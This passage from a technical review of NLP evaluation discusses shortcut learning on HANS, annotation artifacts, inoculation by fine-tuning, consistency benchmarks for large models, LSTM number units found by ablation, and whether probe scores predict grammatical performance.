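McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, none of them identical to a test item. BERT then scored 100% in all six parts of HANS, and its score on the ordinary test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT was evidently able to learn the distinctions, but little in MultiNLI had required it to.

Another network in the same experiment, the decomposable attention model, did lack a necessary ability. It does not use word order, so it cannot distinguish "The lawyer visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyer". Even after the extra training, it was right on only 26% of the lexical overlap examples where the shortcut fails, and its ordinary score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

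BERT had seen every template in training, so its perfect score does not mean that it had learned the correct general rule. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training with six templates left out each time and tested BERT on those. It scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects without having seen that template. But when they left out passives that do entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on them fell to 0%, although it had scored 100% on them with no extra training. The remaining passive examples were all "not entailed", so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

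The benefit also carried over unevenly to another dataset, made up of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On examples where the shortcut fails, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Later models on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave part of HANS to chatbots without training them on the task. Each cell gives accuracy where the shortcut is right, then where it is wrong:

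| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |

Llama 2 behaves much like BERT. Mistral scored 96.2% on examples where the correct answer was "not entailed" but only 53.9% where it was "entailed", which suggests that the high score came from a bias against answering "entailed". GPT-4 avoided the lexical overlap shortcut and partly avoided the others. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on the difficult constituent examples from 80% to 94% but lowered it on the subsequence ones from 73.5% to 61.3%.

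These chatbots are several generations old, and developers rarely report inference test results for new models. BERT itself still has the problem. In *UNMASK* (2026), after ordinary training on the task, it scored 10%, 1% and 5% on the examples where the shortcuts fail. Among the methods that discouraged shortcuts without spoiling its other answers, the best raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%.

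### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Adding 30,000 examples is an expensive way to diagnose a failure. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a cheaper one. They take a model already trained on an ordinary dataset and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training, on a small number of examples from the challenge set. Then they test it again on both sets:

| Result after fine-tuning | Liu and colleagues' interpretation |
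|---|---|
| The challenge score rises to about the original score, which holds steady | The ordinary training data lacked examples of this kind |
| Neither score changes | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't repair |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains misleading clues |

In 2018, Naik and colleagues made five "stress tests", mostly by altering MultiNLI sentences. One adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". Neither addition changes the right answer, but both lowered the scores of inference networks. After further training on 100 examples from either test, one network recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on that test and still did well on ordinary sentences, so the earlier failures came from a gap in the training data.

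Misspelled words gave the second result, as fine-tuning hardly helped, even for a version of the network that could process individual letters. A test with very long premises gave the same result, although it had lowered that network's score by only 2.5 points before fine-tuning.

In the numerical test, a network has to work out, for example, whether 350 pounds of cement is less than 750 pounds. One network regained all its lost accuracy after training on 100 examples, but did substantially worse on ordinary sentences. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to answer over 80% of the test correctly. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the label "neutral". The fault was in the test, which measured much less than its name suggests.

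A reading comprehension test with a distracting sentence added to the end of each passage also gave the third result. After training on 400 of these examples, a network had recovered over 60% of the lost accuracy, probably by learning to ignore the last sentence, which may contain the answer in an ordinary passage. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same pattern in a larger transformer that judged statements about tables. Fine-tuning the model on 100 to 300 altered examples raised its score on the altered tests but lowered it on the original ones.

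Inoculation separates the explanations less reliably than the table suggests. A network that recovers after 100 examples may have learned only to ignore the phrase "and true is true", and might still fail on a different irrelevant phrase. If fine-tuning has no effect, the network may just need more examples. The method also fails when most of the challenge set has the same label, because the network can learn to give that label every time. Liu and colleagues left out Naik's antonym test because its answer is always "contradiction".

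A model can also appear to fail because of problems with the labels. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one example, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model. In another, most people agreed with the model rather than the official label.

### Clues that give the answer away

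The numerical test shows that a high score can come from clues unrelated to the intended ability. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for such clues in ordinary inference datasets by training a simple classifier that never saw the premise. Without the premise, the task should be impossible. Yet the classifier was right 67% of the time on the earlier SNLI dataset and about 53% on MultiNLI. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

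The clues, known as annotation artefacts, come from how people wrote the sentences. For SNLI, online workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To write the false sentence quickly, many added "not" or "nobody". For the one that might be true, they often added a reason or purpose, such as that a woman selling bamboo sticks was providing for her family. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may also have contributed, since their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

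Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sentences into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full inference networks scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, compared with 86.5% overall. The second group contains only sentences where the clues failed, so any model that uses them should do worse there. But 72.7% is about twice the accuracy of guessing, so the network had also learned something from the premises.

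Deleting the easy sentences doesn't solve the problem. If researchers remove the contradictions that contain "no", most of the remaining sentences with "no" are entailed or neutral, so the word becomes a clue to those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across labels. HANS does this to some extent by pairing templates where the shortcut works with similar ones where it fails.

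### Test items seen in training

A model may also pass because the test was in its training text. To check for this, Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each test item, they calculated the share of its tokens that belonged to a run of eight tokens also found in the training text. They compared each model's score on all items with its score on items that had little or no overlap. If the model had benefited from memorising items, the first score should be higher.

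A search for exact runs of tokens found almost no overlap between HANS and the two models' training text. Much of MultiNLI overlapped, but this did not raise the models' scores, probably because its premises come from published texts and the training text contained them without the hypotheses or answers. This is reassuring for these two models, but such a search can't find close paraphrases or new sentences built from the same templates. BERT's perfect score on HANS shows how much those can help.

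### The same score from different rules

Two models with the same score on a test may have learned different rules, even if the test has no clues and nobody has seen its items before, because a finite test can't cover every sentence on which the rules give different answers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary sentences, and any two gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. On the HANS examples where subject and object change places, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

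*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful models as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words. It cites a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues that found the two groups also differ in their weights. Moving gradually from one model's weights to another's causes a large rise in errors only when the models belong to different groups.

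These results also weaken conclusions drawn from failures. The 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the first HANS study came from a single training run, and other runs of the same network did much better. However, none of the 100 runs scored nearly as well on these examples as on ordinary ones, so the general conclusion that BERT tends to learn the shortcut from MultiNLI still holds.

### Searching for failures

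HANS can find only the failures its designers thought of. Researchers can search for adversarial examples, which Belinkov and Glass's survey describes as minimally altered inputs, without a theory of what the model has got wrong. In text, the size of a change is hard to judge. Changing "now" to "not" replaces one letter and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while changing "film" to "movie" replaces the whole word and keeps the meaning the same. Researchers therefore limit the number of edits, or allow only synonyms or words with similar vectors. One method from 2018 keeps a population of altered sentences, scores them by their effect on the model's prediction, and develops the most promising ones further.

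A successful search for adversarial examples shows that the model fails on at least one input close to a given sentence. It doesn't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, or what they have in common. The examples are also tailored to the model under attack, so they are a poor basis for comparing models. A designed challenge set uses the same items for every model and links each failure to a known property of the sentence.

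### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined designed questions with a search for failures. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that caught some model out:

1. They wrote 321 new questions and required at least one of five models to fail each one at least once in four tries.
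2. They wrote four variants of each question, for example with different names or a different layout. Each variant also had to defeat at least one model in a slightly larger panel. This left 315 families of five questions.
3. Four people answered each original question without tools. In 251 families, at least three of them got it right.
4. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115 families.
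5. They dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, which left 544 questions.

Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times. From the number of correct answers c, they estimated the probability that four tries would all be right:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% by the usual measure but only 5/15, or 33%, by this one. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the probability of getting all 16 tries right:

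| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Sixteen tries across a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

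The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try, but average 86% when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do and don't show which simple things it can be relied on to do. Each of these five models got at least one try right in every family, so the researchers conclude that they rarely lack the ability but often fail to use it consistently.

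However, one correct answer in 16 is a lenient test of ability, because a model can pass it while failing one of the four questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to do something like this. It scores almost the same for one try as for four in a row, so its results hardly vary between tries, and most of its failures must come from a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Averaged over all 18 models, such questions account for about half of the shortfall, and inconsistent answers to the same question account for the rest.

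A model that lacked an ability altogether should fail whole families, but failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. This supports Kelly and colleagues' conclusion. But models tended to fail the same question in each family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, so it was probably harder in some way that the audit missed.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and longer reasoning helped little with those. In another 8%, the models accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. As in HANS, a rule that usually works gives the wrong answer to the altered riddles.

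Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models get wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. It also has no comparable human score, because nobody tested whether a person could answer a whole family correctly four times over. On a single try at the original questions in the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of the 544 questions, to keep the rest out of future training data.

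## Do the methods agree when applied to the same model?

A challenge set can show which sentences a network gets wrong, but not what inside the network causes the errors. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause by applying a challenge set, ablation, activation plots and probes to one network. This was the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on nonsense sentences.

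### Two units out of 1,300

The challenge set had seven types of sentence, from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Lakretz and colleagues tested the intact network, then retested it with the activation of each of its 1,300 hidden units fixed at zero, one unit at a time.

Removing either of two units brought accuracy on sentences with attractors down to around chance level, and no other unit did this consistently. Unit 988 mattered when the subject was singular, and unit 776 when it was plural. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points:

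| Sentences | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |
| Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences | 93.9% | – | 75.3% |

Researchers who had used only the Wikipedia sentences would probably have overlooked unit 988.

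Ablation showed that the two units mattered but not how they worked, so Lakretz and colleagues plotted the units' gate and memory values word by word. They had worked out in advance what a unit would have to do to carry number past another noun, and both units came close to doing it. At the subject, each unit clears its old memory and stores the new number. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so a later noun such as "cars" can't overwrite the number stored at "boy". The one exception was that the input gate did not close completely on the word just after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", where the second noun determines the number.

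These plots are better evidence than Karpathy and colleagues' coloured passages, because Lakretz and colleagues picked the units for their effect on the output and plotted them afterwards.

### What the probes added

Removing any single unit had little effect on the easy sentences, which suggested that the network also stored number somewhere else. To check, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the units except 776 and 988. They trained it to predict the subject's number from the activations at the subject, then tested it at every later word, using only sentences whose two nouns differ in number.

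The probe on the short-range units did well until the second noun, where its AUROC fell to about 0. A score of 0.5 would mean that the information had been lost, but a score near 0 means that the probe gave the wrong answer almost every time, because the units now encoded the number of "cars". Probes on the two number units stayed accurate throughout. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units, and removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of the same size.

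Ablating one unit at a time could not have revealed the short-range units, since the others can make up for the loss of any one. But probing the whole network at the subject would, alone, have shown only that number was decodable, not that just two units carry it past an attractor.

The researchers used another probe to look for what controls the gates of the number units. This probe predicted how many phrases are still incomplete at each word, a measure of depth in the parse tree. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth usually increases along a sentence, so they chose test words for which depth and position were unrelated. The probe reached an R² of 0.85.

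Unit 1150 was one of a few units with especially large weights in this probe. Its activation rises between the subject and the main verb and drops right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the forget gates of the two number units are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average, and its weights to their input gates are 16 and 7 below it. When unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their contents rather than update them at new nouns.

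This part of the account has the weakest support. Removing the syntax units as a group made agreement across an attractor worse, but unit 1150 did not stand out when the researchers removed units one at a time. Other units probably help control the gates.

Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the two number units nearly always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect, but did not test, that the short-range units sometimes outweigh these two. That would explain how a probe can recover information from a network that then gives the wrong answer, as in the translation and Basque experiments.

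### A prediction from the mechanism

If only two units can carry number over a distance, the network should fail when it has to track the number of two subjects at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this in an Italian LSTM in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They first confirmed that this network also had a small set of such units for number and for gender. They then used sentences like "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", in which the number units already store the plural of "boys" when the network reaches "father".

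As predicted, the network handled the outer verb ("know") but did worse than chance on the inner one ("watches"). Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance. The researchers could not have predicted the network's failure from a probe score or an average on a challenge set, because they needed to know how few units the network used for the task.

### The same approach in transformers

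In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched for important units in seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using all 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP. For each type, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activations differed most in size between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed a random 1% of units.

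In GPT-2 XL, 1% is 768 units. The comparison with the LSTM is rough because the 7.6 points are an average over many kinds of pairs, some easy and some hard. Still, the difference is what one would expect if these models don't tie a property to a single unit. The average loss also varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 12.7 in Mistral and 0.8 in DeepSeek.

Measuring activations and removing units (ablation) did not always give matching results. For every type of sentence pair, the two halves of the data identified largely the same units, with an overlap of 63% to 95%. But the types with the most consistent units were not the ones where ablation did the most damage. A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error yet have little influence on which sentence the model assigns a higher probability.

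### Do higher probe scores go with better grammar?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models from which syntax is easier to decode also do better on tests of grammar. They compared 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 that predict the next word, seven that read text in both directions, and four from the T5 family, which have a separate encoder and decoder.

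For each model, they trained three syntax probes on newspaper text: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that first rotates the representation and then stretches or shrinks each direction, and a head-word probe. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it also recovers the direction of the links. They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and scored the resulting parse trees. Separately, they measured each model's accuracy on the BLiMP pairs.

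A better model may have better representations of everything, and so do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe, which predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. It compares only words with the same part of speech, so grammar should be no help. They fitted

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

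where y is a model's BLiMP accuracy, x₁ its score on a syntax probe, x₂ its score on the control probe and ε the error. They also fitted each probe alone, with these results:

| Probe used alone | β | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, with rotation | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, same layers as the structural probe | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
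| Control, same layers as the head-word probe | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe accounts for, minus a deduction that can make the value slightly negative for a useless predictor. None of the syntax probes significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy. The only probe that did was a control, and its effect was tiny.

The researchers next analysed 13 grammatical phenomena separately, correcting for multiple tests. The two structural probes predicted accuracy on reflexives such as "themselves", with an adjusted R² of 0.27 and 0.36. They did not predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement, where the slope was slightly negative. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms ("Aaron broke/broken the unicycle") about as well as the structural probes predicted accuracy on reflexives, so an isolated correlation of this size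 is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

An overall tree score might hide a connection between the probe's results and the model's choices, because most links in a tree have nothing to do with the error in the pair. So Agarwal and colleagues picked four difficult sets and checked only the link that should matter, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model disagreed on 40% to 60% of sentences, about as often as two coin tosses would. In these cases, either the probe found the link and the model preferred the wrong sentence, or the reverse.

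They also compared whole-tree scores within each model. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong.

### Why might the scores diverge?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probes do not reliably measure a model's syntactic knowledge, and that behavioural tests remain the standard. They think the results suggest that the syntax a probe can decode is largely disconnected from how a model processes sentences, but they do not explain how this happens. They did not change the models' activations, so they could not check whether the models use the syntax trees that the probes decode.

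Some of the divergence may be statistical. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, but with 32 models a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a modest relationship. The models' BLiMP scores were also fairly close together, which makes any predictor look weak. Agarwal and colleagues mention this as a problem for the head-word probe. Still, probe scores would be a poor practical guide even if the true correlation were 0.28, because they would account for only 8% of the variation.

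Putting all 32 models into the same regression may also have hidden a relationship within one kind of model. Models that read in both directions can use later words as well as earlier ones, and they need a different scoring method on BLiMP.

The probe's own mistakes are another likely cause. The structural probe has trouble with distance and intervening nouns, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that it also does worse on deeply nested words. If the probe fails on "prints" and "aggravate" because of its own limitations, we have no reason to expect the model to fail on the same sentences. The "correct" trees came from an automatic parser, which adds errors unrelated to the model.

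A model may also be able to choose the right verb form without a full syntax tree. The LSTM handled most sentences with two units for number and some signal of when the main verb was due. A structural probe measures how well the whole tree can be recovered, so two models could get different probe scores and still do equally well on subject-verb agreement.

### Probing for grammaticality itself

A fairer comparison would test the probe and the probabilities on the same task. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, did this with 25 models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is the direction between the average representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fitted it on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then counted how often it gave the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair the higher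 score.

The probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points lower to 6.9 points higher than that of the models' own probabilities. Probabilities were more accurate in small models, but the gap narrowed or reversed in larger ones. The probe did better on some phenomena in nearly every model, and probabilities did better on others, so the differences were not just noise. The probe also did more than detect improbable sentences. When Li and Kim fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.

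In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies they damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On English tests of grammar, the probe was more accurate than the probabilities of all six models they studied. On pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, it did worse. Without any training on other languages, the probe for Gemma-2-9B chose correctly in 75% of Chinese pairs, against 62% for probabilities, but in 84% of Dutch pairs, against 86%.

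A probability depends on grammar, plausibility and word frequency, while a probe's labels train it to focus on grammar, so it is unsurprising that the two give different answers. Li and Kim call the measures complementary and suggest that some grammatical information in the representations never affects the probabilities. That may be true, but neither study tested it by altering the representations and measuring the effect on the output.

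Even small choices in scoring can change the result. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, tested BERT in five ways on words like "any" and "ever", which normally need a negative or a question. Two of the tests used the same classifiers, trained to label sentences as acceptable or not. The first required the right label for both sentences in a pair, and the second required only a higher score for the acceptable one. Suppose a classifier gives "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" a score of 0.9 and "Mary has eaten any cookies" 0.6. It fails the first test because it labels both sentences as acceptable, but passes the second because it scores the acceptable one higher.

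By the lenient measure, BERT had mastered every context in which these words can appear, but the strict measure and the probes showed that its knowledge was uneven. The researchers recommended using several methods together.

### The wider literature

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 on syntax in transformer language models. They collected 3,074 results and recorded how each study reached its conclusions.

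Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information from the models. On BLiMP, the models averaged 72%, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are not comparable because the first is a percentage of studies and the second is a percentage of sentence pairs. The BLiMP average also includes small models and models trained on little text, so it understates what good models can do. The best model in the review matched or beat people in seven of the 11 categories compared.

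In behavioural tests, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers and words like "ever". In probing studies, by contrast, the success rate was about the same for all phenomena. Graichen and colleagues see this as further evidence that a probe's success does not reliably measure how well a model represents syntax or whether the model uses it.

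Part of the contrast may come from how they recorded the results. They classed each probing study as a success, a failure or mixed. This could hide real differences between phenomena, because a probe with 75% accuracy and one with 98% could both count as successes.

Publication bias could have a similar effect. Researchers are more likely to write up a probe that works, and journals are more likely to accept it. If 100 teams ran probes, 60 succeeded, and all the successes but only a quarter of the failures were published, 86% of the 70 published papers would report success. If failures are more common for difficult phenomena, leaving them out also makes the phenomena look more alike than they are. The BLiMP average is probably less exposed to this bias, because a paper can still report a low score. However, researchers can choose which scores to include, and only 11 of the 25 papers with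 BLiMP results gave a score for each category. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge publication bias but have no way to measure it.

The evidence in the review is also narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. In 69% of the articles, English is the only language tested. Only 13% of the articles compare models that read in both directions with models that predict the next word, although nearly all chatbots are of the second kind. 81% of the work is purely observational, so it supports claims about association but not about what a model uses.

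Probing has become less common. The number of probing studies on models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues think researchers had become more aware of the method's limitations, and point to Belinkov's critical review, published in a journal in 2022. Greater awareness probably contributed to the fall, but the review had been available since 2021, and Hewitt and Liang had raised the problem of memorisation in 2019.

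Research on syntax in transformers as a whole also peaked in 2022, and researchers then turned from BERT to models that predict the next word, which few pure probing studies have covered. Some of the decline in pure probing studies comes from how the review labels papers. It classes any study of a model's internal workings as "mechanistic", even if the study includes probes, and probing is one of the two most common techniques in those papers.
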